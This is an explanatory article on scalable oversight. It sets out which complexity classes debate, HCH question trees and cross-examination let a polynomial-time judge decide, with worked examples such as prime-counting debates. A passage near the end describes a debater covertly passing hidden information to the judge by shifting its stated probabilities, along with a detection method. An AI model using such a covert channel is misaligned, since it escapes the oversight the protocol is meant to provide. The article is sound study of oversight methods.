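# Complexity classes reachable by debate, question trees and cross-examination

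## What it means for a method of supervision to reach a complexity class

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to do, or even check, unaided. In much of AI training, a person rates a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards answers that rate well. This stops working once the person can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers have therefore proposed arrangements in which AI systems help the person judge. Some have compared these arrangements using computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

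The best-known proposals are debate and amplification. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AI systems with opposed goals take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge then decides which won. The central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system. The system is then trained to imitate the answers the person gives with this help. Repeated indefinitely, this process approaches an ideal called HCH, a tree of people in which each person can pass subquestions to the people below them.

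Both proposals change the arrangement around the person but leave the person as limited as before. We can use complexity theory to measure how much the arrangement adds. We assume that the person can do only easy computations and the AI systems can do any computation, then determine which problems the arrangement solves correctly.

### From P to the decidable problems

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as "Is this number prime?" Its difficulty is measured by how the work needed to answer it grows with the length of the input, n. For a number, n is the count of its digits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³, up to a constant factor. In exponential time, the number of steps can grow like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. At a billion steps a second, n³ steps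 would take a thousandth of a second and 2ⁿ steps would take about forty trillion years.

The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. One such problem is evaluating a Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Given the variables' values, a computer can quickly work out whether the formula is true. For example, (x or y) and (not x or not y) is true exactly when x and y differ.

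NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true, and the proof is a setting that does. For the small formula above, x true and y false is a proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example on his blog, Computational Complexity, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). He asks whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. Given such a group, anyone can confirm it with 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

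SAT has the form "there is a setting such that...", written ∃x ∃y. Harder questions mix "there is" with "for all" (∀). With ∃x ∀y in front, the small formula becomes a false statement, because whatever x is, y might equal it, but with ∀x ∃y it becomes a true one, because y can always be the opposite of x. The quantifiers work like moves taken in order in a game, and with this formula the player who moves last wins.

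The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" alternate. Its second level, Σ₂P, contains the problem of deciding whether a formula has an equivalent with at most s symbols. The answer is yes if *there is* a formula of at most that length such that, *for all* settings of the variables, the two formulas agree. In general, ΣₖP allows k blocks of quantifiers, where k must not depend on the length of the input.

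If k grows with the input, the result is PSPACE, which is usually defined as the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long it takes. Memory is a looser limit than time because an algorithm can reuse it. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below 2ⁿ, which an algorithm can do by going through the numbers one at a time and storing little more than a running total.

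The standard PSPACE problem is TQBF ("true quantified Boolean formulas"). The task is to decide whether a Boolean formula preceded by any number of alternating quantifiers is true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, but an algorithm can explore them one branch at a time, trying each variable as true and then as false, and it only has to remember the current branch.

EXP is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, where the exponent may be any polynomial in n. One example is deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position on an n-by-n board with no move limit, where play can last for exponentially many moves. Games with a polynomial limit on their length, such as turn-limited Go, stay within PSPACE. Everything in PSPACE is also in EXP, because a machine with m bits of memory has only about 2ᵐ possible states and would loop forever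 if it repeated one.

NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. For a problem in NEXP, every yes-answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time, and the proof may be exponentially long. The standard example is Succinct-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula far too long to write out is satisfiable. The input is a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that describes the formula by taking the number of a clause and outputting that clause.

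A formula could have 2¹⁰⁰ variables in a ring, with two clauses forcing each neighbouring pair to differ, as in the small formula above. It would have too many clauses to write down, but a circuit with a 101-bit input could produce any one of them by doing little more than adding one to a number. This formula is easy to satisfy because the ring has an even number of variables, so their values can alternate between true and false. For a less regular circuit, the obvious proof that the formula can be satisfied is the whole list of 2¹⁰⁰ truth values.

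R is the class of decidable problems, those that some algorithm always answers correctly in finite time, however long that takes. One example is deciding whether a statement about whole numbers is true, when the statement may use addition, equality and quantifiers but not multiplication. Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is outside R because no algorithm solves it for all programs.

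### Complete problems, and which gaps are certain

A reduction translates one problem into another. For example, a reduction can turn the problem of colouring a map red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries match into the problem of satisfying a logical formula. The formula has three variables for each country, one per colour. One clause for each country requires at least one of its colours, and three clauses for each border forbid the two sides to share red, green or blue. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the map has such a colouring. Four countries that all border one another yield 22 clauses that no setting of the variables can satisfy together.

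A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. SAT is complete for NP, TQBF for PSPACE and Succinct-SAT for NEXP. To show that a supervision method reaches all of PSPACE, it is enough to prove that it handles TQBF, because a polynomial-time judge can reduce any other problem in the class to TQBF without help.

Each class in the sequence P, NP, the polynomial hierarchy, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP, R contains those before it, but this doesn't imply that each is larger than the last. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. D takes exponential time. No polynomial-time program can give the same answers as D on every input, because when D is given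 that program's text, padded until 2ⁿ exceeds the program's running time, it gives the opposite answer. A similar but subtler argument separates NP from NEXP.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, though most complexity theorists believe both. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, "by man or machine". The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger conjecture, that SAT with three variables per clause needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. Its refutation in October 2026 leaves P versus NP open. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not even give subexponential time for all of NP.

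So some claims about supervision depend on unproven assumptions about complexity classes. If P equals PSPACE, then in this model a polynomial-time judge could in principle decide alone everything it can decide with debaters. A method that reaches NEXP certainly goes beyond what the judge can decide alone, because NEXP contains EXP, which is larger than P. NEXP is believed, but not proven, to be larger than PSPACE.

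An oracle is a black box that answers questions of some fixed kind in a single step. A result relativises if it still holds when every party has the same oracle. Some oracles make P and NP equal and others make them differ, so no technique that relativises can settle P versus NP (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). For supervision, an oracle is a natural model of human judgement, because people can ask a judge for a verdict but don't have the judge's source code. A proof that depends on reading such code may not carry over to a human.

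### The judge as an algorithm

To relate supervision by people to complexity classes, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which takes a question q and whatever the AI systems have said, and outputs a single bit. They also put no limit on the models' computing power, so the only remaining constraint is the supervision. H can vary from problem to problem. For Go, it checks the rules and counts the score, and for TQBF, it evaluates a formula.

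The classes then correspond to ways of training. If H answers questions directly, a model can only learn to copy H, which gives P. If the model instead proposes a solution x and H checks it, the method can determine whether there is an x that H accepts, which gives NP. If an opponent, Bob, can also reply to the x proposed by the first model, Alice, with an objection y, Alice wins only if her x survives every possible objection, which is the ∃x ∀y pattern of Σ₂P.

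| Statements before the verdict | Question the outcome answers | Class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P | supervised learning |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | two-round game |
| k, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, ...) | ΣₖP | k-round game |
| polynomial in the length of q | the same, with more quantifiers for longer q | PSPACE | game of variable length |

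The last row is the theorem for which the paper is known, and its proof treats each quantifier as one debater's turn to speak.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, generalised the idea in 2020 to proposals that are not games. His definition assumes a human who can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder. Training and models can be of any strength, and the human can consult the model as an oracle during training. A proposal for training a model "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which every optimal model gives the right answer on every input. A model is optimal if it does as well as possible on the proposal's training objective, given that strategy. "Reaching" a class means the same as accessing it, except that when the proposal is a debate, optimal play by both debaters replaces the optimal model.

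The definition requires every optimal model to answer correctly. If a model that answers incorrectly could also be optimal, the proposal would fail, because the training objective would not favour the correct model.

A proof that a method reaches a class gives only a lower bound, because it uses one strategy for the judge, and a better strategy may reach a larger class. For example, Hubinger first proved that the plain-text form of HCH reaches PSPACE, and then, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), found a strategy with which it reaches EXP. The same work lists P for imitation of a human, PSPACE for debate, NEXP for debate with cross-examination, and R for a form of HCH whose messages can point to texts of any length. Differences between entries on such a list may reflect how hard people have looked for strategies as well as what the methods can do.

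Reaching a class also doesn't mean that the judge can check the answers. In the earlier example, ∀x ∃y with the formula that is true when x and y differ, the statement is true, and a competent second player, who chooses y, always wins. But if the first player sets x to true and the second mistakenly sets y to true as well, the judge correctly finds the formula false and rules against the second player, which is the wrong verdict on the original statement. With two variables, anyone could notice the mistake by going through the alternatives, but with a thousand, the judge sees one line of play out of an astronomical number and has to trust that both players chose well.

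For problems in NP, a judge can verify a satisfying assignment without trusting the model that found it. But if the model returns no assignment, the judge can conclude that none exists only by trusting that an optimal model would have found one. The definition assumes that training yields models that deserve this trust, but whether it ever does is a separate question.

### Growth rates and human limits

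When Hubinger published his first list of proposals by class, some readers objected that complexity classes are the wrong measure for people. A class describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as inputs get longer without limit, but a person has a fixed memory and a fixed working day. Nobody can sort a trillion names by hand, even though sorting is in P. Yet most people could, with patience, work out whether a formula with five short clauses is satisfiable, which is an instance of the NP-complete problem SAT. Under the strict definition, the mismatch is even worse, because any problem with a cap on the length of its inputs is in P, since an algorithm can store all the answers in a table.

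Even for computers, theoretical results can differ from what works in practice. Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity that P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or might differ from NP while existing solvers do well on the cases people care about.

Irving and colleagues wrote that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only" and that they did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They wanted to show that, in theory, the only limits could be the strength of the models and the ability to train them, rather than the supervision. Hubinger, replying to readers, also described his proofs as something like analogies, useful for getting a sense of how powerful each proposal is.

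That reply keeps the comparison between arrangements but gives up the literal claim that a human judge plus two debaters would solve PSPACE problems. The comparison does not depend entirely on inputs growing without end. For example, to count the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ directly, a judge working alone would have to test about 10³⁰ numbers. In the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, the two sides halve the disputed range about a hundred times, and the judge does some addition along the way and tests a single number at the end. Debate therefore reduces the judge's work even at this fixed size, provided the judge can complete a hundred small steps without error.

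## How two competing debaters let a polynomial-time judge decide PSPACE

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater first states an answer to the question, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making statements, up to a fixed limit. One debater's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by helping the other.

Their example is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. This continues until one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. The debaters choose their own answers, so Alice could have answered Bali too. The debate is needed only during training, and afterwards a system can state its answer without debating.

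For yes-or-no questions, we can simplify the game by having Alice always argue for yes and Bob for no. The judge is the polynomial-time algorithm H, and the total length of the statements is at most polynomial in the length of the question. A debate decides a problem if Alice can force a win whenever the true answer is yes, and Bob can whenever it is no.

### What each further statement adds

The earlier example from Σ₂P illustrates why the table in the previous section pairs each number of statements with a particular complexity class. The problem is to decide whether a Boolean formula has an equivalent with at most s symbols. If only Alice speaks, she can write down a short formula, but H has no known way to confirm in polynomial time that it always agrees with the original. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ settings to compare.

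If Bob can reply, he only has to name one setting on which the two formulas differ. H evaluates both formulas on that setting and rules for Bob if the results differ and for Alice if they agree. When Alice's formula is equivalent to the original, no such setting exists. When there is no short equivalent, every formula Alice can offer differs from the original on some setting, which Bob can name. Two statements are therefore enough to decide the problem, one for the "there is" in its definition and one for the "for all".

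A third statement would let Alice answer Bob's objection, which adds another "there is" at the end. In general, Alice can force a win in a debate of k statements exactly when there is an opening statement such that, for all replies, there is a further statement, and so on for k turns, after which H accepts. This is the definition of ΣₖP, so debates with k statements decide exactly the problems in that class.

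When k is fixed, the class depends on who speaks first. If Bob opens, the quantifiers start with "for all" and the class is ΠₖP. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) uses debates with a fixed, even number of alternating arguments, and considers questions that belong to both classes at the corresponding level. For these questions, the debater who proposes an answer can force a win if and only if the answer is correct, whether it is yes or no. When the number of statements can grow with the question, it no longer matters who speaks first, because we can add an opening statement that H ignores.

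### A quantified formula is already a debate

Debate can decide all of PSPACE if it can decide TQBF. Alice sets each "there is" variable and Bob sets each "for all" variable, in the order the quantifiers appear. H then puts the values into the formula and rules for Alice if the result is true.

The formula from the previous section that is true when x and y differ has four possible transcripts.

| x | y | Do x and y differ? | Winner |
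|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | Bob |
| true | false | yes | Alice |
| false | true | yes | Alice |
| false | false | no | Bob |

With ∀x ∃y in front, Bob chooses x, and Alice wins by choosing the opposite value for y. With ∃x ∀y, Alice chooses x first, and Bob wins by choosing the same value for y. Both games use the same table and H and differ only in the order of play.

The players take more turns when there are more variables. By the meaning of the quantifiers, the statement is true exactly when Alice can force a win. Debate therefore decides TQBF, and with it every other problem in PSPACE.

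### Why these debates go no further than PSPACE

A computer with polynomial memory can also work out who would win such a debate without any debaters. It searches the possible transcripts one branch at a time, as it would search the settings of a quantified formula. In the game with ∀x ∃y, it might begin with x and y both true, where Bob wins. It goes back one move, tries y false and finds that Alice wins. Alice would choose that value, so the computer records that she wins when x is true. It then erases everything else about that branch and reuses the space to examine x false. Alice wins there too, so she wins the debate.

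A debate with 100 statements of 20 bits each has about 10⁶⁰² possible transcripts. The search needs 2,000 bits for the transcript it is examining, about one more bit per statement to record whether the debater making it has found a winning option, and the memory H uses. H runs in polynomial time, so it uses at most polynomial memory.

Such a debate can therefore decide only problems in PSPACE, and it can decide all of them. No strategy for the judge can make debate decide problems outside PSPACE as long as the transcript has polynomial length and H evaluates it in polynomial time.

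Some questions need more moves than a debate allows, such as who wins a board game that can last an enormous number of moves. Irving and colleagues suggest letting a debater, Alice, answer that the game will go on too long to resolve in, say, 100 moves. She and her opponent, Bob, then play it out, with Alice trying to delay the end and Bob trying to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. If he can't, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play. The debate has then settled the smaller question of what players can force in 100 moves, which is within its reach.

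Complexity theorists had proved the equality decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied machines that branch in two ways. At an existential step, the machine accepts if at least one possible next step leads to acceptance, and at a universal step, it accepts only if all of them do. They proved that the problems these machines solve in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE. If the machine may use only k alternating blocks of steps, starting with an existential one, the problems are those in ΣₖP.

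Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) describes the same model as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a fixed polynomial-time judge then determines the winner. This is the debate game with bits in place of sentences. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also traces the idea of provers with unlimited computing power convincing a polynomial-time verifier to work on alternating machines. Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on the debate game, with a person as the judge.

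A single prover with no opponent can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of the correct answer to any PSPACE problem, but this requires a very different technique.

### Counting primes by halving

The formula game proves that every problem in PSPACE has a debate, but few people would recognise a translated formula as an argument. Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate is easier to follow, and a small example shows each move.

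There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven. She must split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to seven. The true numbers are four and two, which add up to six, so at least one of Alice's numbers must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong number, and Alice has to split that half in the same way.

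| Range | Alice's claim | True count | Alice's split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

After four splits, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 times 5 and rules for Bob.

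Alice could have put the error somewhere else. If she had claimed five and two at the first split, Bob would have picked the lower half. If she had claimed six and one, both numbers would have been wrong and Bob could have picked either. Two numbers that add up to a wrong total cannot both be right, so Bob can always pick a half for which her number is wrong. But if Alice claims six at the start, she can give the true numbers at every split. Whichever halves Bob picks, he reaches a single number about which she is right.

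For n-bit numbers, n splits are enough, because each additional bit doubles the range but adds only one split. For 100-bit numbers, even the fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. Bob may have to do that much work to find which half is wrong, but the model puts no limit on his computing power.

Debaters could argue about the average of a large data set in the same way, by giving the averages of smaller and smaller parts. The judge would need to understand which part of the data each claim is about. This is easy for a range of numbers but may not be for, say, a collection of medical records.

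### Halving a long computation

The count of primes splits into independent pieces because whether 15 is prime doesn't depend on whether 14 is. In a simulation, each step starts from the result of the previous one, but halving still works if the debaters argue about the state of the computation at chosen moments.

Suppose a rule doubles a number and keeps only the last two digits. Starting from 1, eight steps give 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 28 and 56. Alice claims that the final number is 76. She must first give the number after four steps, and she truthfully says 16. Her claim now implies that four more steps lead from 16 to 76. This is false, so Bob picks the second half.

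Alice must next give the number after six steps. She says 19, because 19 leads to 76 in two steps. But 16 doesn't lead to 19 in two steps, so Bob picks that half. For the number after five steps, Alice says 32, which is correct, and Bob picks the single step from 32 to 19. The judge doubles 32, gets 64 instead of 19, and rules for Bob. Each time, Alice made one half of her claim true, but this left the error in the other half.

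*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives a protocol for any deterministic computation of T steps that uses S bits of memory. Alice claims a result and gives the computation's middle state, Bob picks one half to challenge, and they repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left for the judge to check. If Alice's claim is true, she can run the computation once and always give the correct middle state, so she wins whichever halves Bob picks. If her claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever middle state she gives, because two true halves would make a true whole. Bob picks a false half each time, so the step the judge checks is false.

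The number of rounds is about the logarithm of T, so a simulation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes about a hundred rounds. The judge reads one state per round, or about S × log T bits in total. This is manageable if each state is small enough to write down, a condition that cross-examination avoids. Irving and colleagues draw the more general lesson that an argument that seems to be one long chain can become a short debate if one debater first says where the chain stands halfway and the other then chooses which half to discuss.

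The same debate explains why TQBF is PSPACE-complete, a fact the earlier proof used. Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved this in the 1970s, and *Savitch's Theorem, PSPACE, PSPACE-Completeness* (Bun, 2023) presents the proof as a game about midpoints. Suppose m bits can record a complete snapshot of a machine, including its memory and what it is about to do. The machine has at most 2ᵐ snapshots, so if it accepts its input, it does so within 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that it gets from its starting snapshot to an accepting one within 2ᵐ steps, and the debaters halve the number of steps in her claim m times.

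To turn the game into a formula, let Ψᵢ(C, D) mean that the machine gets from snapshot C to snapshot D in at most 2ⁱ steps. The obvious definition is that there is a middle snapshot E for which Ψᵢ₋₁(C, E) and Ψᵢ₋₁(E, D) both hold. But this contains two copies of the formula for the level below, which contains two copies of the one below that. With 100 levels, the full formula would contain 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the simplest one. Giving Bob's choice its own variables, X and Y, avoids the doubling:

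Ψᵢ(C, D) = ∃E ∀X ∀Y [if (X, Y) is (C, E) or (E, D), then Ψᵢ₋₁(X, Y)]

Alice names the midpoint E, and Bob then picks the half he disputes by naming its two ends, X and Y. If he names anything other than one of the two halves, the "if" condition fails, so the bracketed statement is true and he loses. The definition now uses the level below only once. Each level adds a number of symbols roughly proportional to m, so the whole formula is roughly m² symbols long, and a polynomial-time algorithm can write it out.

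The length of the debate is also roughly the square of the memory the computation uses. Chandra and colleagues proved that an alternating machine can do in about S² steps what an ordinary machine does with S bits of memory. A computation that needs a thousand bits of memory would become a debate of around a million bits, with about a thousand rounds and a midpoint of about a thousand bits in each.

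### How one line of argument can stand for a whole tree

Alice's claim about the primes up to 16 depends on a tree of smaller claims, with 16 individual numbers at the bottom. The judge sees one path of four splits through the tree and tests the number at its end. Irving and colleagues argue that a single path is evidence about the whole tree if strong debaters chose it.

The branches that nobody visited count as evidence because Bob could have visited them. If Alice had made an error in one of them, Bob would have gone there and won, provided he could see the error. Suppose instead that he picks halves at random, and that Alice's only false claim about a single number is that 15 is prime, as in the example. He then reaches 15 once in 16 debates on average. With 100-bit numbers, he would find a single error about once in 10³⁰ debates, and the judge's test would be almost worthless.

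The argument also needs a rule that a debater who loses one point loses the debate. Alice's count implies 16 statements about single numbers, and 15 of them are true. A judge who went by the share of true statements would rule in her favour, even though her total is wrong. The debaters also could not examine every point before the judge decides, because each split would leave both halves to settle. After n splits they would have 2ⁿ points to settle, which is the entire tree.

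Under this rule, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. This may seem strange to people who judge human debate competitions, where debaters lose credit if they don't respond to all of their opponent's arguments, as Irving and colleagues note. They worry about a case in which Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. Alice wins under the rule, but a human judge may still be inclined to believe Bob because of the convincing point.

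Debaters also have to stick to what they have said. If Alice answers Alaska, hears Bob say Bali and then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali beat her original answer. Otherwise she could drop each false claim just before Bob exposed it. For the same reason, a debater who attacks a long proof has to say where the *first* mistake is, so that she can't blame an earlier step when her objection fails.

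An experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that this commitment matters. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of an image, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to it. The honest player won for 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. The players chose their moves by searching through possible games, so the experiment tested the rules more than any trained skill at debating.

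Losing a debate on a single point makes sense when every part of an argument has to be true. It works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, because one of them can be wrong while the conclusion is right. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated that confidence. A debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine through a simple operation such as addition, as the prime counts do, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether it works in general.

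### When the simulation is noisy

Halving a simulation works only if each step has one correct result. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose whichever outcomes support her claim. Suppose a simulation tosses a fair coin 128 times and counts the heads. Alice claims that the count was 128, which has a probability of about 3 in 10³⁹, and that it stood at 64 after 64 tosses. Bob can dispute either half, but both describe something that could happen. After seven rounds, only a single toss remains, and Alice says it came up heads. The judge has no reason to object, since half of all tosses do.

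The theorem still holds, because it is about problems with definite answers. Irving and colleagues point out that we could make the simulation deterministic by including all its random numbers in the question. But the debaters would then have to work out what happens for those exact numbers. They thought practical systems probably couldn't learn to do this, especially in chaotic environments, where tiny differences soon grow large.

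Bob could instead argue that the run as a whole is implausible, because heads and tails should roughly balance over 128 tosses. This would work for coins, but Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading run has such an obvious sign. Bob could also present another run, with equally plausible steps and a very different result, to show that Alice's run doesn't settle the question. However, a dishonest Bob could do the same when Alice's run is typical. Irving and colleagues left the problem open in 2018.

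Brown-Cohen and colleagues later found a protocol in which neither debater controls the noise. At each step, Alice states the probability p that the next bit of the computation is 1. Each side then contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, subtract 1 if the sum is 1 or more, and set the bit to 1 if the result is at most p. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, so with p = 0.5 the bit is 1. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one side draws its number fairly.

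Alice can still lie about p, but Bob can stop the debate and challenge her value. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out a study and says that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins.

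Small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the proof assumes a limit K on how sensitive the computation is. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K × ε. The number of samples the judge needs grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof amount to about 20 million samples for the one disputed step, so the theorem describes how the judge's work grows but can't be used to estimate how much work a real debate would take.

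The protocol also loses the advantage of halving because it goes through the computation step by step. A computation of T steps takes T rounds, so an exponentially long simulation would need an exponentially long debate.

Alice also has a little freedom in choosing p, because the judge has to tolerate small errors. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that she can use this freedom to send the judge information unrelated to the question, by moving her stated probabilities slightly up or down. Each round may carry only a tiny amount, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while her chance of winning hardly changes. To limit this, they have the protocol compare her reports over a sliding window of rounds, where a persistent bias is easier to detect than in any single report.

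## What question trees can decide, and how depth and pointers change it

In a debate, two opponents choose one path through a tree of possible arguments. In amplification, the whole tree contributes to the answer, and all participants work towards the same goal.

Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016) describes the ideal form of such a tree. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it his best precise definition at the time of "a human's enlightened judgment".

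A reader of the post described how Hugh might prove a mathematical conjecture this way. Hugh can't prove it directly, but he sees that it would follow from three smaller results, A, B and C, so he asks the machine for a proof of each. The copy of Hugh who receives A splits it into Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy who receives Aa can prove it directly. The copies pass their proofs back up the tree until Hugh can put his own together. Because the copies can't see one another's work, they might prove the same small result thousands of times in different parts of the tree.

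In weak HCH, the people exchange plain text of limited length, while in strong HCH their messages may also contain pointers to texts of any length. What the tree can decide depends on whether pointers are allowed and on how many levels the tree may have.

### Training a model to replace the tree

Nobody could assemble millions of copies of a person, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model M to give the answers that the tree would give. M learns to predict the answer a person H gives when M answers H's subquestions.

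At first M answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help. M learns to copy those answers. H can then answer questions that break down into the simple ones, M learns these too, and the range of questions slowly grows. Each training example involves only one person and a few answers from M, however large the tree it represents.

If training succeeds perfectly, then for every question q,

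M(q) = H(q, M)

where H(q, M) is the answer H gives to q with M's help. Hugh's machine satisfies the same equation by definition. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name imitative amplification for this kind of training, because M imitates a person whom M is helping.

The equation doesn't always determine M. Suppose Hugh passes every question to M unchanged and repeats its answer. The equation then only requires M to agree with itself, so a machine that always answers yes and one that always answers no both satisfy it. When readers raised this problem, Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions unless every line of subquestions ends. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to rule it out.

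Under Hubinger's definition of reaching a class, every optimal model has to answer correctly, so a proof about HCH needs a strategy for H that leaves only one solution. A strategy does this if each subquestion is simpler than the question it came from, until H can answer without help. H can also attach a limit to each question on how many more times anyone may divide it.

### Trees of polynomial depth decide exactly PSPACE

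Let n be the length of the original question. Each person in the tree is a copy of the polynomial-time judge H. Suppose the number of levels and the length of every message are at most polynomial in n. The limit on message length has to be based on the original question, because if people could ask subquestions twice as long as the question they received, messages 100 levels down could be 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the original.

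Such a tree can decide TQBF, the standard PSPACE problem, which the debaters solved by taking turns to set the variables. The person at the top asks two subquestions, whether the rest of the statement is true when the first variable is true and whether it is true when that variable is false. If the variable's quantifier is "there is", the person answers yes when at least one of the answers is yes. If it is "for all", both answers must be yes. A person who receives a formula with every variable already set evaluates it.

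A question tree can check the statement that for all x there is a y that differs from x, where x and y are each true or false. The person at the top asks one copy about x true and another about x false. Each of these asks two more copies, one for each value of y, and hears one yes and one no. One yes is enough for "there is a y", so both answer yes. The person at the top needs two yeses for "for all x", so also answers yes. If the statement were instead that some x differs from every y, the two copies in the middle would each need two yeses, so they would both answer no, and so would the person at the top.

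With n variables, the tree has n levels of subquestions, and each question is about as long as the original formula. Both the depth and the question length are within the limits, so trees of polynomial depth can decide every problem in PSPACE.

These question trees can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can do everyone's work one branch at a time, just as it can work out who would win a debate. It only has to keep notes on the people along the current path, who are waiting for answers. For a formula with 20 variables, that is at most 21 people, although the tree contains more than two million.

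Irving and colleagues describe debate as matching the definition of PSPACE in terms of polynomial-length games, and amplification as matching the definition in terms of polynomial-depth recursion. However, the two methods involve very different amounts of human work.

| Variables in the formula | Questions in the tree | Moves in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 20 |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 100 |

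At one question a minute, one person would need almost four years of nonstop work to go through the tree for 20 variables. People could save some of this work by skipping the second subquestion when the first answer settles the matter. Suppose the 20 quantifiers alternate, the statement is true, and everyone who has a "there is" variable tries the right value first. People still have to check both values of each of the ten "for all" variables, so they evaluate the formula for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, settings. In the debate, Bob picks one value for each of those variables, and the judge evaluates a single setting.

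The debate takes less work because the judge relies on Bob to pick the values most likely to expose an error. The tree doesn't need anyone cleverer than H, since everyone in it is a copy of H, but only the ideal tree has this advantage. In amplification, a person who asks M about a formula with 19 variables left gets an answer immediately, and M has to be right about something that would otherwise take more than a million people to work out.

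### Shallow trees and shallow debates

The two methods reach the same class only when their depth can grow with the question. A tree with a fixed number of levels can decide only problems in P. A person with polynomial time can ask only polynomially many subquestions, say n². Three levels of subquestions then need at most n² + n⁴ + n⁶ people, which is about a million for n = 10. This total is polynomial in n, so a polynomial-time algorithm can do all their work.

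A debate with a fixed number of statements climbs the polynomial hierarchy instead, one level for each statement.

| Levels of subquestions, or statements | Tree | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | NP |
| 2 | P | Σ₂P |
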